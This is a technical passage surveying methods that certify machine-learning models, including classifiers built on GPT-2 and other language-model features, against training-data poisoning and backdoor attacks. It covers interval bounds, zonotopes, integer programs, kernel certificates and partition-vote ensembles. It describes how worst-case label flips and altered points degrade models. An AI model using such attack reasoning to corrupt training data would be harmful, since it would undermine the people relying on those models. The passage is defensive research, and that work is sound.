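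| Household electricity use | 2,049,280 | Network with one layer of 50 hidden neurons | Up to 10,000 | 1 |
| MNIST digits | 60,000 | Linear model with 32 features | 60,000 | 3 |
| Retinal scans | 97,477 | Last dense layer of an image network | 6,000 | 2 |
| Steering a car | 31,573 | Dense layers of an image network | 10,000 | 2 |
| Film reviews | 40,000 | Network with 100 hidden neurons, on features from GPT-2 | Whole dataset | 3 |

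These are unusually short training runs. On MNIST and the film reviews, each batch holds the whole dataset, so three epochs are just three updates. Neural network training often takes thousands of updates with much smaller batches, which would make AGT's intervals too wide to be useful.

In the half-moons experiment, AGT certified the largest area of test inputs when training points could only be removed, and the smallest when they could be replaced. The inputs it couldn't certify lay around the boundary between the two classes.

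On the electricity data, Sosnin and colleagues bounded the model's average squared error instead of individual predictions. The bound was still informative when all 10,000 points in every batch could shift slightly. Wider or deeper networks and smaller batches weakened the guarantee. A higher learning rate made the model learn faster, but it also made the bounds worsen faster.

The MNIST experiment allowed only labels to change. AGT works poorly on tasks with many classes, partly because it bounds each class's probability separately, without using the constraint that the probabilities add up to one. To make the task easier, Sosnin and colleagues compressed each image to 32 features. This doesn't affect the proof, because the compression uses only the images, which the attacker can't change.

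AGT was compared with published figures for two other methods. It certified more predictions than randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to the labels, when few labels were changed. Deep Partition Aggregation did better than AGT at every number of changed labels tested, but it took about 20 hours to certify an ensemble of 3,000 models, while AGT took a few seconds to certify a single model.

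### Fine-tuning larger networks

The retinal-scan task was to tell normal images from abnormal ones. The network had two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 filters, that detect local patterns, followed by a dense layer of 100 units. Sosnin and colleagues first trained it without images of drusen, the rarest kind of abnormality. They then fine-tuned only the last dense layer with batches of 6,000 images, half of which showed drusen, and assumed that an attacker might have altered some of these.

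The model's accuracy before fine-tuning is a useful threshold. If certified accuracy falls below it, AGT can't rule out that the attacker has caused fine-tuning to make the model less accurate. When only labels could change, certified accuracy fell below the threshold at about 600 wrong labels per batch, or 20% of the drusen images. When only pixels could change, it did so at about 500 images per batch once the attacker could shift each pixel by more than 0.02. The guarantee weakened faster when both could change.

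Backdoor attacks were much harder to rule out because the attacker can also alter the test image. Even with no poisoned training data, shifts of 0.009 in the test image's pixels pushed certified accuracy below 50%.

The steering experiment used PilotNet, a network that predicts a steering angle from a camera image. It has convolutional layers with 24, 36, 48 and 64 filters and dense layers with 100, 50 and 10 units. Sosnin and colleagues trained it on five videos, then fine-tuned the dense layers on a sixth, which had difficult lighting and in which some of the recorded angles might be wrong. Fine-tuning reduced the error on the new video, but the certified bound on that error rose with the number of wrong angles and was very sensitive to how wrong each could be.

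The film-review experiment first appeared in *Certification for Differentially Private Prediction in Gradient-Based Training* (2024). The learner trained a small network to tell positive reviews from negative ones, using GPT-2, an early large language model, only to convert each review into 768 numbers. The proofs of stability reduced the noise needed to make predictions differentially private.

As with the CLIP features in the nearest-neighbour tests, all three certificates assume that the earlier training data were clean.

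### FullCert: every point may move

FullCert, by Lorenz and colleagues, also computes an interval for every parameter, but it allows every feature of every training point to shift by up to ε. The test input may shift as well, so one certificate covers both poisoning and adversarial examples. FullCert doesn't handle removals or replacements.

Lorenz and colleagues tested three-layer networks. They reached a certified accuracy of 75% on 1,000 points in two crescents with ε = 0.001, and 60% on 9,831 MNIST images of ones and sevens with ε = 0.0001, where guessing would give 50%. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, a shift of 0.0001 is about one fortieth of a grey level, the smallest change an ordinary image file can record.

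They also varied ε on the crescents, using two-layer networks and ten random seeds each. Certified accuracy averaged 83.9% at ε = 0.0001, 71.5% at 0.01 and 36.7% at 0.1. At the largest value, only some seeds led to divergence.

Lorenz and colleagues got higher certified accuracy after full training when they first trained the model on 100 clean examples, so that it started closer to the optimum. Batch size hardly mattered, with certified accuracy of 72.5% for batches of 50 and 70.5% for batches of 1,000. This differs from AGT's results because a larger batch can't dilute the altered points if every point is altered.

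FullCert slowed training more than AGT did. A run on the crescents took 7.6 seconds, compared with 0.5 for ordinary training, and an MNIST epoch took 2 seconds, compared with 0.38. Lorenz and colleagues attribute this to their software library, which was less optimised than standard ones. They also note that the underlying software rounds numbers without guaranteeing that intervals stay wide enough. The mathematical proof is sound, but a computed certificate could in principle be wrong because of rounding. They expect the effect to be negligible.

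### Zonotopes: remembering where uncertainty came from

Intervals grow in part because they don't record that two uncertain quantities depend on the same thing. A zonotope is a shape that records this by representing each quantity as a central value plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1.

In the earlier example with the optimum at 3, the parameter interval [1.0, 1.2] becomes θ = 1.1 + 0.1e, where e is one such unknown. The gradient is θ − 3 = −1.9 + 0.1e. Subtracting a tenth of it from θ gives

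1.1 + 0.1e + 0.19 − 0.01e = 1.29 + 0.09e,

which is exactly the true range, [1.2, 1.38]. The two terms in e partly cancel, so the range gets narrower, as it does in real training.

*Learning from Uncertain Data* (Zhu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses zonotopes to verify ridge regression when both features and labels are uncertain. The gradient multiplies uncertain features by each other and by uncertain parameters, and the number of these products grows exponentially with the number of steps. The paper's system, ZORRO, replaces each product with a new, independent unknown, and merges unknowns when there are too many. Both operations over-approximate, and the paper shows a case in which they make the zonotope grow forever, even though a zonotope of modest size contains all the correct parameters.

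ZORRO avoids this by not simulating the steps at all. It looks directly for a fixed point, a zonotope that another step of gradient descent would leave unchanged, and builds it in three parts:

1. The centre is the ordinary ridge solution for the central values of the data.
2. The terms that depend on the original unknowns come from a system of linear equations.
3. The terms for everything that ZORRO approximated form a box, rotated or stretched to fit more closely. One equation per parameter ensures that a further step would produce a box of the same size.

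Zhu and colleagues prove that the result contains the best parameters for every possible dataset. Because the result describes where training ends up, the number of steps and the order of the data don't matter.

The tests of ZORRO used records of 392 cars to predict fuel consumption and records of 1,338 people to predict medical insurance charges. When only labels were uncertain, ZORRO certified all the predictions in some settings where an interval method by Meyer and colleagues certified few. This comparison overstates ZORRO's advantage, because that interval method is the fast approximation, and the exact formula for least squares already solves the problem for labels. ZORRO's real advance is in handling uncertain features, which the formula can't do. ZORRO certified fewer predictions when the cars' weights were uncertain than when the labels were similarly uncertain, because uncertain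 features produce more products to approximate.

In these experiments, Zhu and colleagues decided in advance which records were uncertain. That suits missing or rounded values in a database, but an attacker could choose any n records to alter. The method also depends on the simple form of the ridge gradient, and they say that extending it to other kinds of model is challenging.

### From stability to a bound on new data

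*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) uses AGT to bound the generalization gap, which is how much higher a model's loss is on new data than on its training data. A learner has a small average gap if replacing one training point never changes its loss by much. Previously, researchers could prove this stability only under restrictive assumptions about the learner, and the resulting bounds were often too loose to be informative. AGT can compute a bound for an actual training run.

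One run with n = 1 is not enough, because the theory concerns the average over all datasets that might have been drawn, and the dataset at hand could be unusually stable. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker therefore also consider larger budgets. Take a dataset that differs from T in k points, and then replace one more point. Both versions are within k + 1 replacements of T, so AGT's parameter set for that budget contains both models and limits how much their losses can differ. The bound for each k then gets a discount of e^(−βk), where β is a number chosen in advance, since more distant datasets matter less. If B is an upper bound on all the discounted values, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of T,

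average gap ≤ B × exp(β√((N/2) ln(1/δ)) + Nβ²/8),

where N is the number of training points. For β = 1/√N and 95% confidence, the factor after B is about 3.9 for any N.

Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker report bounds that are orders of magnitude tighter than those of other sound computational methods. In their largest experiments, they train classification heads, the final layers that turn a language model's output into a class, on top of modern large language models. AGT only has to bound the head's parameters, as it did for the film reviews, because the language model stays fixed.

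## Exact answers from integer programming

AGT's intervals are too wide partly because the altered training points can differ from one parameter to the next. An integer program avoids this by representing the altered dataset, the whole training run and the final prediction in one set of equations. A general-purpose optimisation program, called a solver, then searches for the most harmful dataset. Sosnin and colleagues published such an integer program in 2026 and describe it as the first sound and complete method for models trained by gradient descent.

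### Branch and bound

A mixed-integer program has some variables that must be whole numbers and others that can take any value. As in Gupta and colleagues' integer program, each training point i has a variable sᵢ that is 1 if the attacker alters the point and 0 if not.

Suppose a model predicts that a loan applicant will repay, and an attacker may flip up to two of three training labels. Flipping any one label lowers the applicant's score by 4. Flipping two lowers it by only 5, because their effects overlap. The damage is

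4(s₁ + s₂ + s₃) − 3(s₁s₂ + s₁s₃ + s₂s₃), where s₁ + s₂ + s₃ ≤ 2.

The solver starts with an easier problem, called a relaxation, in which each sᵢ can be any number from 0 to 1. The relaxation also replaces each product, such as s₁s₂, with a new variable that must be at least 0 and at least s₁ + s₂ − 1. If s₁ and s₂ are both ½, this variable can be 0, although the true product is ¼. Setting all three sᵢ to ½ therefore gives a damage of 6, which is the relaxation's maximum. A real attack can't flip half a label, but the relaxation includes every real attack, so no real attack does more than 6 damage.

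Next, the solver splits the problem into two branches, one with s₁ = 0 and one with s₁ = 1, and solves the relaxation of each. Both relaxations have a maximum of 5. Flipping labels 2 and 3 does 5 damage, so this is the worst possible attack and the search ends. On larger problems, the solver keeps splitting and discards any branch whose relaxation has a maximum no higher than the damage of the worst attack found so far. In the worst case, the number of branches doubles with each additional yes-or-no variable.

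Throughout the search, the solver tracks the damage done by the best attack it has found and a proven upper limit on the damage any attack could do. The limit is valid even if the solver stops early. Suppose it had stopped before branching, with an attack of 5 and a limit of 6. The limit would prove the prediction stable if the applicant's score were 7 above the threshold, while the attack would flip the prediction if the score were only 4.5 above it. The solver needs to continue only if the score is between 5 and 6 above the threshold.

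### Writing a training run as equations

The program of Sosnin and colleagues covers two-class problems with labels 0 and 1, as well as regression. For a linear classifier, it has five parts:

1. **Data.** The budget is the constraint s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N ≤ n. The altered label ỹᵢ is another yes-or-no variable, which must equal the original label unless sᵢ = 1. If features can shift by up to ε, then xᵢ − εsᵢ ≤ x̃ᵢ ≤ xᵢ + εsᵢ, so an unaltered point can't move.
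2. **Forward pass.** The model's score for a training point is w·x̃ᵢ plus a bias.
3. **Loss and gradient.** The hinge loss is max(0, 1 − (2ỹᵢ − 1) × score), which is zero once the score is on the correct side by at least 1. A yes-or-no variable hᵢ records whether the loss is still active. The gradient for w is then −(2ỹᵢ − 1)hᵢx̃ᵢ. (The paper prints −2ỹᵢhᵢ for the first part, which must be a misprint, since points with label 0 would then never affect training.)
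4. **Parameter update.** An equation for each weight applies the usual gradient-descent update. The program repeats parts 2 to 4 for every training step, with a new set of variables each time.
5. **Test prediction.** A yes-or-no variable for each test input is 1 if its final score is at least zero. The solver maximises the number of wrong predictions.

With a single test input, the number of wrong predictions is 0 or 1, so a correct prediction is proven stable once the proven limit falls below 1. With 40 test inputs, a limit of 7 proves that at least 33 predictions are correct after training on any dataset in the family, but it doesn't identify which ones.

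Sosnin and colleagues can also change the attacker's goal. To cover backdoor attacks, for example, they would let the test input vary too.

### Why products make solving hard

At the first training step, the weights are known starting values. From the second step on, they depend on the altered data, so w·x̃ᵢ multiplies unknowns by unknowns. Checking a finished model against changes to the test input avoids this problem because the weights are constants.

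The products also build up from step to step. With one weight, one training point and squared error, the weight contains x̃² after the first step, x̃⁴ after the second and x̃²⁰ after the tenth. Giving the weight at each step its own variable avoids these high powers, because each equation then multiplies only two unknowns at a time. But this requires many equations, and the relaxation of each one is loose. If two unknowns range from 0 to 1 and both are ½, their product is ¼, but the standard relaxation allows anything from 0 to ½. If the ranges are ten times as wide, the uncertainty at the midpoint is a hundred times as large.

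A linear model is easier to verify if only labels can change, because the features are constants. Every remaining product involves a yes-or-no variable, so linear inequalities can express it exactly.

The number of yes-or-no variables is also a problem. Training on 80 points for four epochs requires 320 variables just to record when the loss is active. A hidden layer of 50 neurons would add 16,000 more, because the program must record whether each neuron is on for each point in each epoch.

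### Tightening the program

To switch a neuron or a loss on and off, the program needs lower and upper bounds on its input. Suppose a neuron's input is 0, so its output should also be 0. If the bounds are −10 and 10, setting the yes-or-no variable to ½ allows an output of up to 5. Bounds of −1 and 1 would allow at most 0.5. The initial bounds can come from an interval method such as AGT. Sosnin and colleagues then tighten the program in two ways.

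First, they narrow the range of the final test scores, which has accumulated looseness over the whole training run. Doing this separately for 20 test inputs would take 40 extra optimisation problems, each about as hard as the original, so they use one auxiliary input that can stand in for any of the 20. This takes only two extra problems.

The second change is for attackers who can replace training points with anything. The basic program must allow wide ranges for every point, because any of them might be replaced. The improved version keeps the original points, with their narrow ranges, and adds n poisoned points with wide ranges. Yes-or-no variables then select which original point's gradient each poisoned point replaces.

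A local search also helps the solver find better attacks. It starts from the best attack so far, swaps a few of the altered points for unaltered ones, retrains many models in parallel, and passes any better attack to the solver.

They tested these changes on Iris data with eight replacements. The two tightening steps made the proven limit fall faster but hardly affected the best attack. The local search quickly found strong attacks, which greatly reduced the time to prove an attack was the worst possible.

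### What the solver proved

All the experiments used linear models and a limit of one hour per problem.

| Dataset | Training points | Features | Changes allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (two species) | 80 | 4 | 8 points replaced | Tightening and local search sped up the proof |
| Diabetes (regression) | 320 | 10 | 50 labels shifted by up to 0.5 | Worst attack makes the training loss oscillate |
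| Halfmoons (two crescents) | 100 | 9, computed from 2 | Labels flipped | Worst attack proven for up to 5 flips |

On Halfmoons, flipping a few labels moved the boundary between the classes and caused many errors. With six or more flips, the solver ran out of time before proving which attack was worst, but its bound was still a valid certificate.

For label flips on a dataset this small, the solver can handle only slightly more flips than brute force can. There are about 4 million ways to flip up to four of 100 labels, and about 79 million ways to flip up to five. Sosnin and colleagues note that their local search can complete the proof for budgets of about four by retraining on every possibility. The integer program is more valuable when features or numerical labels can change, because there are then infinitely many possible datasets and brute force is impossible.

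Earlier incomplete methods gave a certified accuracy of 0% in all these settings. Sosnin and colleagues attribute this to the small datasets. On Iris, for example, each batch has 20 points, so eight replacements could affect 40% of a batch. AGT's published experiments used batches of thousands. Even before it starts branching, the integer program's limit is never worse than that of the interval method that supplied its ranges.

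### Between exact programs and intervals

Solving only the relaxation, without branching, saves time. If all its constraints are linear, the relaxation is a linear program, which is solvable in polynomial time. In the three-label example, it gives the limit of 6 instead of the true maximum of 5. The result is looser than an exact answer but can be tighter than intervals, because the constraints still connect the unknowns to one another.

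Another option is to divide training into windows of a few steps each. The solver finds the lowest and highest value of each parameter at the end of the first window, and the next window starts from these ranges. Each program is much smaller than one for the whole run, but the ranges passed between windows, like AGT's intervals, omit which parameter values can occur together and which training points the attacker altered. Longer windows lose less of this information but take longer to solve.

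AGT can use any of these approaches instead of intervals. Sosnin and colleagues compare interval bounds with linear and integer programs that can cover several training steps, and also consider parameter sets more general than boxes.

### MIBP-Cert: one step at a time

*MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) uses windows of a single training step. It encodes each step's data changes, forward pass, loss, gradients and update as one program, then solves that program twice per parameter to find the lowest and highest values the parameter could take after the update.

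Their worked example shows how integer programming gives tighter bounds than intervals within a step. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, range from 0 to 2. One hidden neuron computes x₁ + x₂ and the other computes x₁ − x₂, with negative results set to zero. The network's output is the second neuron minus the first. Intervals put the first neuron in [0, 4] and the second in [0, 2], so the output appears to be between −4 and 2. The integer program finds the true maximum, which is 0 because x₁ − x₂ can never exceed x₁ + x₂ here.

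The parameter ranges can also shrink during training, because the program includes the subtraction in the update. In the earlier example with the optimum at 3, the program would find the true, narrower range, as a zonotope does. Lorenz and colleagues observed no divergence in their experiments, but their theoretical argument for this assumes a convex loss, which neural networks generally don't have.

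They allowed every training point to shift by up to ε and compared certified accuracy with FullCert, their interval method.

| Dataset | ε | FullCert | MIBP-Cert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two crescents | 0.001 | 82.2% | 82.0% |
| Two crescents | 0.01 | 71.5% | 81.4% |
| Iris, two species | 0.1 | 88% | 100% |
| Iris, two species | 0.3 | 20% | 40% |
| Iris, three species | 0.02 | 64% | 68% |
| Breast cancer | 0.001 | 83% | 94% |
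| Breast cancer | 0.01 | 38% | 51% |

MIBP-Cert has little advantage over FullCert on the crescents when the shifts are tiny, but the advantage grows with ε. Its results also vary much less between random seeds. At ε = 0.01 on the crescents, the standard deviation was 0.06 percentage points, compared with 11.2 for FullCert.

An integer program can also describe changes that a simple range can't, such as a missing answer that must be one of five options. Lorenz and colleagues used a health survey of 714 adults over 50, with 14 multiple-choice features. They certified 98.6% of test predictions when missing mental-health answers could take any valid value, and 95.8% when missing answers to any question could. When people might have rated their mental health one level too high, they certified 91.5%. Some of the other 8.5% may also be stable because the method is incomplete, although Lorenz and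 colleagues say that over-reporting can alter these predictions. The model was only 56.3% accurate.

Solving time depends heavily on the batch size and ε. In the first two training steps, the solver explored 4 branches with batches of 10 and ε = 0.01, but 174,552 with batches of 100 and ε = 0.1.

### Wide networks as kernel machines

For very wide neural networks, an integer program can leave out the training steps. As a network's layers get wider, each parameter moves less during training, and the network behaves more like a kernel machine, a model that compares the test input with every training point using a similarity measure called a kernel. The kernel here is the neural tangent kernel, whose value Qᵢⱼ measures how strongly a small training step on point i would change the network's score for point j, averaged over random starting parameters.

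With labels of −1 and +1, a suitable loss and infinitely wide layers, the trained network is equivalent to a support vector machine. Its score for a test input t is

y₁α₁Qₜ₁ + y₂α₂Qₜ₂ + … + y_Nα_NQₜ_N,

where training determines the weights α. Each weight lies between 0 and C, a constant that people choose before training. A lower C means stronger regularisation, which limits how closely the model can fit individual labels.

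Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, use this equivalence to find the worst set of label changes. Training the machine is a convex problem, so a few conditions are enough to recognise a fully trained model:

- If a point's score is on the correct side by more than 1, its weight is 0.
- If its score is on the wrong side, or on the correct side by less than 1, its weight is C.
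- If its score is on the correct side by exactly 1, its weight can be anything from 0 to C.

For each training point, two yes-or-no variables record which case applies, and a third holds the altered label. The program still multiplies each label by a weight αᵢ, but the label is always −1 or +1, so the product is either −αᵢ or αᵢ, which linear inequalities can express exactly. The result is a mixed-integer linear program with 3N yes-or-no variables for N training points and no approximation, regardless of how long training would have taken.

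If features change instead of labels, the kernel values change too, and the program then contains products of two continuous unknowns. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) relaxes these products, so its certificates are incomplete, meaning it can fail to certify a prediction that is stable.

### Results for graph networks

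Sabanayagam and colleagues tested graph neural networks, which classify each node in a network using information from its neighbours. One dataset, a two-class version of Cora-ML, has 1,245 scientific papers linked by citations. Only 20 of them are labelled for training, which keeps the integer program small.

With one wrong label, certified accuracy was 79.1% for the best graph network, 52.8% for a weaker one, and 22.7% for an ordinary network that did not use the citations. With four wrong labels, none of the models had any stable predictions. The ranking of the models differed on other datasets.

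Sabanayagam and colleagues also asked how many predictions a single set of label changes could flip. They tested 50 papers at a time and measured the smallest share of predictions that would stay the same. For a standard graph network, that share was 86.4% with one wrong label, 55.6% with two, and 43.6% with either four or five. So although four wrong labels can flip any given prediction, no single choice of four flips them all. They can't explain why the figure levels off. One possibility is that a few wrong labels push nearly all predictions into one class, which leaves the papers already in that class unchanged.

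Certifying one prediction took seconds to minutes, but the joint calculation took 4.2 hours on average and occasionally three days. The integer program grows with the number of classes, and the exact method was too slow for the full Cora-ML dataset, which has seven classes. An incomplete version that treats the classes separately took about 20 minutes per prediction. The two versions gave almost identical results on Citeseer, another citation dataset, where both were feasible.

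### When sorting is enough

The integer program for kernel machines can handle only a few hundred labels, but it becomes unnecessary if C is small enough. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* proves that every weight equals C, whatever the labels are, if

C × (|Qᵢ₁| + |Qᵢ₂| + … + |Qᵢ_N|) ≤ 1 for every training point i.

Under this condition, no training score can exceed 1 in absolute value, because no weight is above C. No point can therefore be on the correct side by more than 1, so training leaves every weight at C. The prediction is then a vote by all the training points, each weighted by its similarity to the test input, so sorting finds the worst label changes, as in least-squares regression.

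This made exact certificates feasible for full-sized image datasets. On CIFAR-10, the method could still certify some predictions after 1,000 training labels (2%) were changed. Its certified accuracy was also well above AGT's.

However, the CIFAR-10 network is in effect a linear classifier, because its one infinitely wide hidden layer has no nonlinear activation. Its inputs are features from another network that was trained on the images without their labels. A small C also lowers accuracy somewhat, though the paper reports that accuracy remains competitive.

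### From the kernel to a real network

Kernel certificates don't depend on a random seed or the order of the data, unlike those for gradient descent. But they are exact only for infinitely wide networks, and all the results above are for that case. For a real network whose narrowest layer has w neurons, the score differs from the kernel machine's by at most a constant times

ln w / √w,

with a probability that approaches 1 as w grows. This shrinks slowly. Widening the layers from 1,000 to 1,000,000 neurons reduces it by a factor of about 16.

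Sabanayagam and colleagues describe the certificate as incomplete for networks that are not wide enough. It could also be unsound for these networks, because a label change that leaves the kernel machine's score just above zero might push the real network's score below zero. A bank could rule this out by requiring the kernel machine's score to stay above zero by more than the largest possible difference between the two scores. This requires knowing the constant in the bound on that difference, and Sabanayagam and colleagues say that working it out is an open problem.

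## Training on disjoint parts and taking a vote

A bank that is free to choose its learner can make stability much easier to prove. In *Deep Partition Aggregation* (DPA), Levine and Feizi divide the training data into k parts that share no points and train one base model on each. The base models vote, and the class with the most votes is the prediction. A changed training point affects only the base model that trains on it, so proving stability only requires counting votes. The method works for any base model, including deep networks whose training runs are far too long for interval methods or integer programs.

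### One changed point, one changed vote

Each training point goes to the part whose number is the remainder when the point's own hash is divided by k, the number of parts. For images, Levine and Feizi use the sum of the pixel values as the hash. With 250 parts, an image whose pixel values add up to 100,003 goes to part 3.

Suppose class c wins the vote on a test input with n_c votes, and a rival class c' has n_c' votes. Let u be 1 if c' would win a tie between the two, and 0 if c would. The prediction can't change from c to c' under up to

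⌊(n_c − n_c' − u)/2⌋

insertions and deletions, where the brackets mean rounding down. The certified radius is the smallest of these values over all rivals. To prove this, take any dataset that differs from the original by r insertions and deletions.

1. Each inserted or deleted point belongs to one part, and the hash leaves every other point where it was. At most r parts are different.
2. Training is deterministic, so a base model whose part is the same casts the same vote. At most r votes are different.
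3. The winner loses at most r votes and the rival gains at most r, so the lead shrinks by at most 2r.
4. Class c still wins if n_c − n_c' − 2r is at least u, which holds for every r up to the stated bound.

For example, suppose 140 of 250 base models vote for A, 90 vote for B and 20 vote for other classes. 25 changes could move 25 votes from A to B, leaving them tied at 115 each. The certified radius is therefore 25 if A wins ties and 24 if B does. Since a replacement counts as two changes, a radius of 25 covers 12 replacements.

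### Keeping the parts separate

The first step of the proof fails if the part a point is assigned to depends on the other points. Suppose a bank assigned its loan applications to the parts in turn. Deleting the first application would move every later one to a different part, and all 250 base models could change. If a hash of each application determines its part instead, deleting an application changes only one base model, so the bank only has to retrain that model to fulfill a deletion request.

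The second step requires each base model to depend only on the contents of its part. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the points within each part before training and fix the random seed. They use the part's number as the seed, because different seeds make the base models less likely to share mistakes.

Information can also leak between parts through data preparation. The training code that Levine and Feizi adapted rescaled images with constants computed from the whole training set, even when it trained on only a subset. One altered image would have shifted these constants and changed the input to every base model. Levine and Feizi instead computed the constants separately for each part.

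### When only labels can change

If an attacker can change labels but not images, the base models can safely share all the images. A variant of DPA first trains a network on all the images, without labels, to turn each image into features. Each base model then learns from these features and the labels in its own part. A changed label can't affect the shared features, so it still changes at most one vote.

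The variant also divides the images differently. It sorts them by their pixel values and assigns them to the parts in turn, which is safe here because the attacker can't add or remove images. This makes the parts equal in size, and an image stays in the same part when its label changes.

The table shows results for both versions. The median radius is the largest budget at which certified accuracy is still at least 50%.

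| Dataset | Possible changes | Parts | Average accuracy of base models | Accuracy of the vote | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Insertions, deletions | 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Insertions, deletions | 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Insertions, deletions | 1,000 | 23% | 45% | none |
| CIFAR-10 | Labels | 50 | 89% | 91% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | Labels | 250 | 86% | 90% | 124 |
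| CIFAR-10 | Labels | 1,000 | 76% | 89% | 392 |
| MNIST | Insertions, deletions | 1,200 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| MNIST | Insertions, deletions | 3,000 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| MNIST | Labels | 3,000 | 58% | 94% | 645 |

The radius cannot exceed k/2, even if the vote is unanimous, so certifying a large radius requires many parts. But more parts leave fewer training points for each base model. With 1,000 parts, each CIFAR-10 base model trains on about 50 images, too few to learn much from pixels alone. Shared features make up for most of this loss. With 50 parts, the label variant's median radius is already as high as the formula allows.

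Brute force would require training about 5 × 10³⁶ models, one for each way to delete nine of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images. DPA requires only its 50 base models, which took about 75 minutes to train on one graphics processor. However, the ensemble's 70% accuracy is far below that of an ordinary network trained on all the images, and the certificate doesn't apply to that ordinary network.

Levine and Feizi took partitioning to an extreme in the task of telling handwritten ones from sevens, giving each of the 13,007 labels its own part. They first sorted the images into two clusters without using labels. Each base model used the label of one image, giving a test image that label if the two were in the same cluster and the opposite label otherwise. Certified accuracy was 95.5% even with 5,952 wrong labels, or 45.8% of the total. This works because the images fall into two natural groups, so the labels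 are needed only to identify which group is which digit.

### Overlapping parts

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, by Wang, Levine and Feizi, introduces Finite Aggregation, which gets larger certificates by using each training point in several base models. The method splits the data into kd small parts and sends each one to d of kd base models. Every base model receives d parts, so it still trains on about 1/k of the data. With d = 1, the method is the same as DPA.

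A changed point can now affect d base models, but they may not all have been voting for the winner. Changing a vote for the winner can reduce its lead over the rival by two, changing a vote for a third class can reduce it by one, and changing a vote for the rival can't reduce it at all. Finite Aggregation adds up these amounts for each small part and assumes that the attacker alters the most harmful parts first.

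In the earlier vote with d = 4, the 1,000 base models cast 560 votes for A, 360 for B and 80 for other classes, so A leads by 200. If a changed point could always turn four votes from A to B, each change would shrink the lead by eight and the radius would be 25, as before. But if changing even the most harmful small part can reduce the lead by only six, 33 changes reduce it by at most 198, and the radius is at least 33.

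The improvement has a limit, which follows from averaging over all the small parts. If the lead is a share m of all votes, changing an average part can reduce it by d(1 + m) votes. The radius therefore can't exceed mk/(1 + m), compared with about mk/2 for DPA. In the example, m is 0.2, so the limit is 41. For a given split of votes, Finite Aggregation can't double the radius, but it can come closest to doing so when the vote is close.

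On CIFAR-10 with k = 250 and d = 16, the finer count increased the radius for 50.4% of test images, by an average of 3.2 changes. On MNIST with k = 1,200 and d = 32, it increased the radius for 58.0% of images, by an average of 17.9 changes. Both comparisons apply the old and new formulas to the same base models. Accuracy on unaltered data hardly changed, but the number of models to train was d times as large.

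### A second round of voting

In the example with 250 base models, 20 voted for neither A nor B, and a simple majority vote ignores how they scored those two classes. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round between the two classes with the most votes, in which every base model votes for whichever of the two it scores higher.

Suppose 15 of the 20 undecided models prefer A, so A wins the second round 155 to 95. If A also wins ties, 30 changes can't overturn this lead of 60, and the radius rises from 25 to 30. If only five preferred A, the result would be 145 to 105 and the radius would fall to 20, so a second round doesn't help every prediction.

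The attacker also has options that a single vote doesn't offer. They can knock A out in the first round by pushing two other classes above it, or help a third class, C, overtake B and then beat A in the run-off. Helping C could work if C is a stronger opponent for A than B is. The certificate has to cover whichever attack needs the fewest changes. If all 20 undecided models voted for C in the first round, C would need 35 changes just to catch up with B, and knocking A out would take 60. The direct attack on the second round still needs the fewest changes, so the radius is 30.

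Rezaei and colleagues combined the run-off with DPA and with Finite Aggregation. They also tested a stronger version of DPA that trains several models with different seeds on each part and averages their scores to produce one vote per part. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with k = 50 at four budgets of insertions and deletions.

| Method | Models trained | 5 changes | 10 changes | 15 changes | 20 changes |
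|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | 50 | 58.07% | 46.44% | 33.46% | 19.36% |
| Finite Aggregation | 800 | 60.55% | 48.85% | 34.61% | 19.90% |
| Finite Aggregation with run-off | 800 | 61.71% | 51.18% | 37.12% | 22.08% |
| DPA with 16 models per part and run-off | 800 | 61.87% | 52.71% | 41.51% | 27.47% |

The gain from Finite Aggregation nearly disappears at 20 changes, while the run-off still adds about two points. The run-off needs no extra training, and it raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 3.14 points when added to plain DPA. With k = 250, training the base models took about 3 hours for DPA with the run-off, compared with 47.3 hours for Finite Aggregation with d = 16.

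Rezaei and colleagues report a much larger gain when they trained 32 models per part. Certified accuracy at 20 changes was 47.61%, compared with 19.93% for Finite Aggregation with the same number of models. Going from 16 to 32 models per part added 20 points on CIFAR-10 at 20 changes, but less than half a point on a set of traffic-sign images.

### Counting the changes that each vote takes

DPA's formula assumes that changing one label is always enough to flip a base model's vote. With CIFAR-10 split into ten parts, the formula therefore can't certify more than five changes, even though each base model learns from 5,000 labels and one wrong label will rarely change its vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, by Mohgaonkar and colleagues, presents EnsembleCert, which replaces DPA's assumption with a calculation that starts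 from the smallest number of label changes needed to make each base model vote for each class.

Suppose four of five base models vote for A and one votes for B, and A wins ties. DPA's formula gives a radius of 1, because two votes must switch from A to B to change the prediction. If switching A's four votes would take 30, 45, 60 and 80 label changes respectively, the smallest successful attack needs 30 + 45 = 75 changes, so the true radius is 74.

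With more than two classes, the attacker has more options. Changing a vote from A to B narrows the gap between them by two. Changing a vote from A to a third class narrows it by only one, but may take fewer label changes. Changing a vote from a third class to B also narrows it by one. For each base model, the attacker picks one of these options or leaves the vote alone, aiming to close the gap with the fewest label changes in total.

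This is a version of the knapsack problem in which at most one item can be chosen from each of several groups. EnsembleCert solves it by adding base models one at a time and recording the fewest training-data changes needed to close the gap by each possible number of votes. For k base models, this takes time proportional to k² for each rival class.

The calculation requires only that B overtake A, even though a third class might end up ahead of both. The certificate is still correct, because if a third class wins, the prediction has changed anyway, and the calculation for that class will find an attack that needs no more training-data changes. The minimum over all rivals is therefore exact if the number of changes needed to alter each base model's vote is exact.

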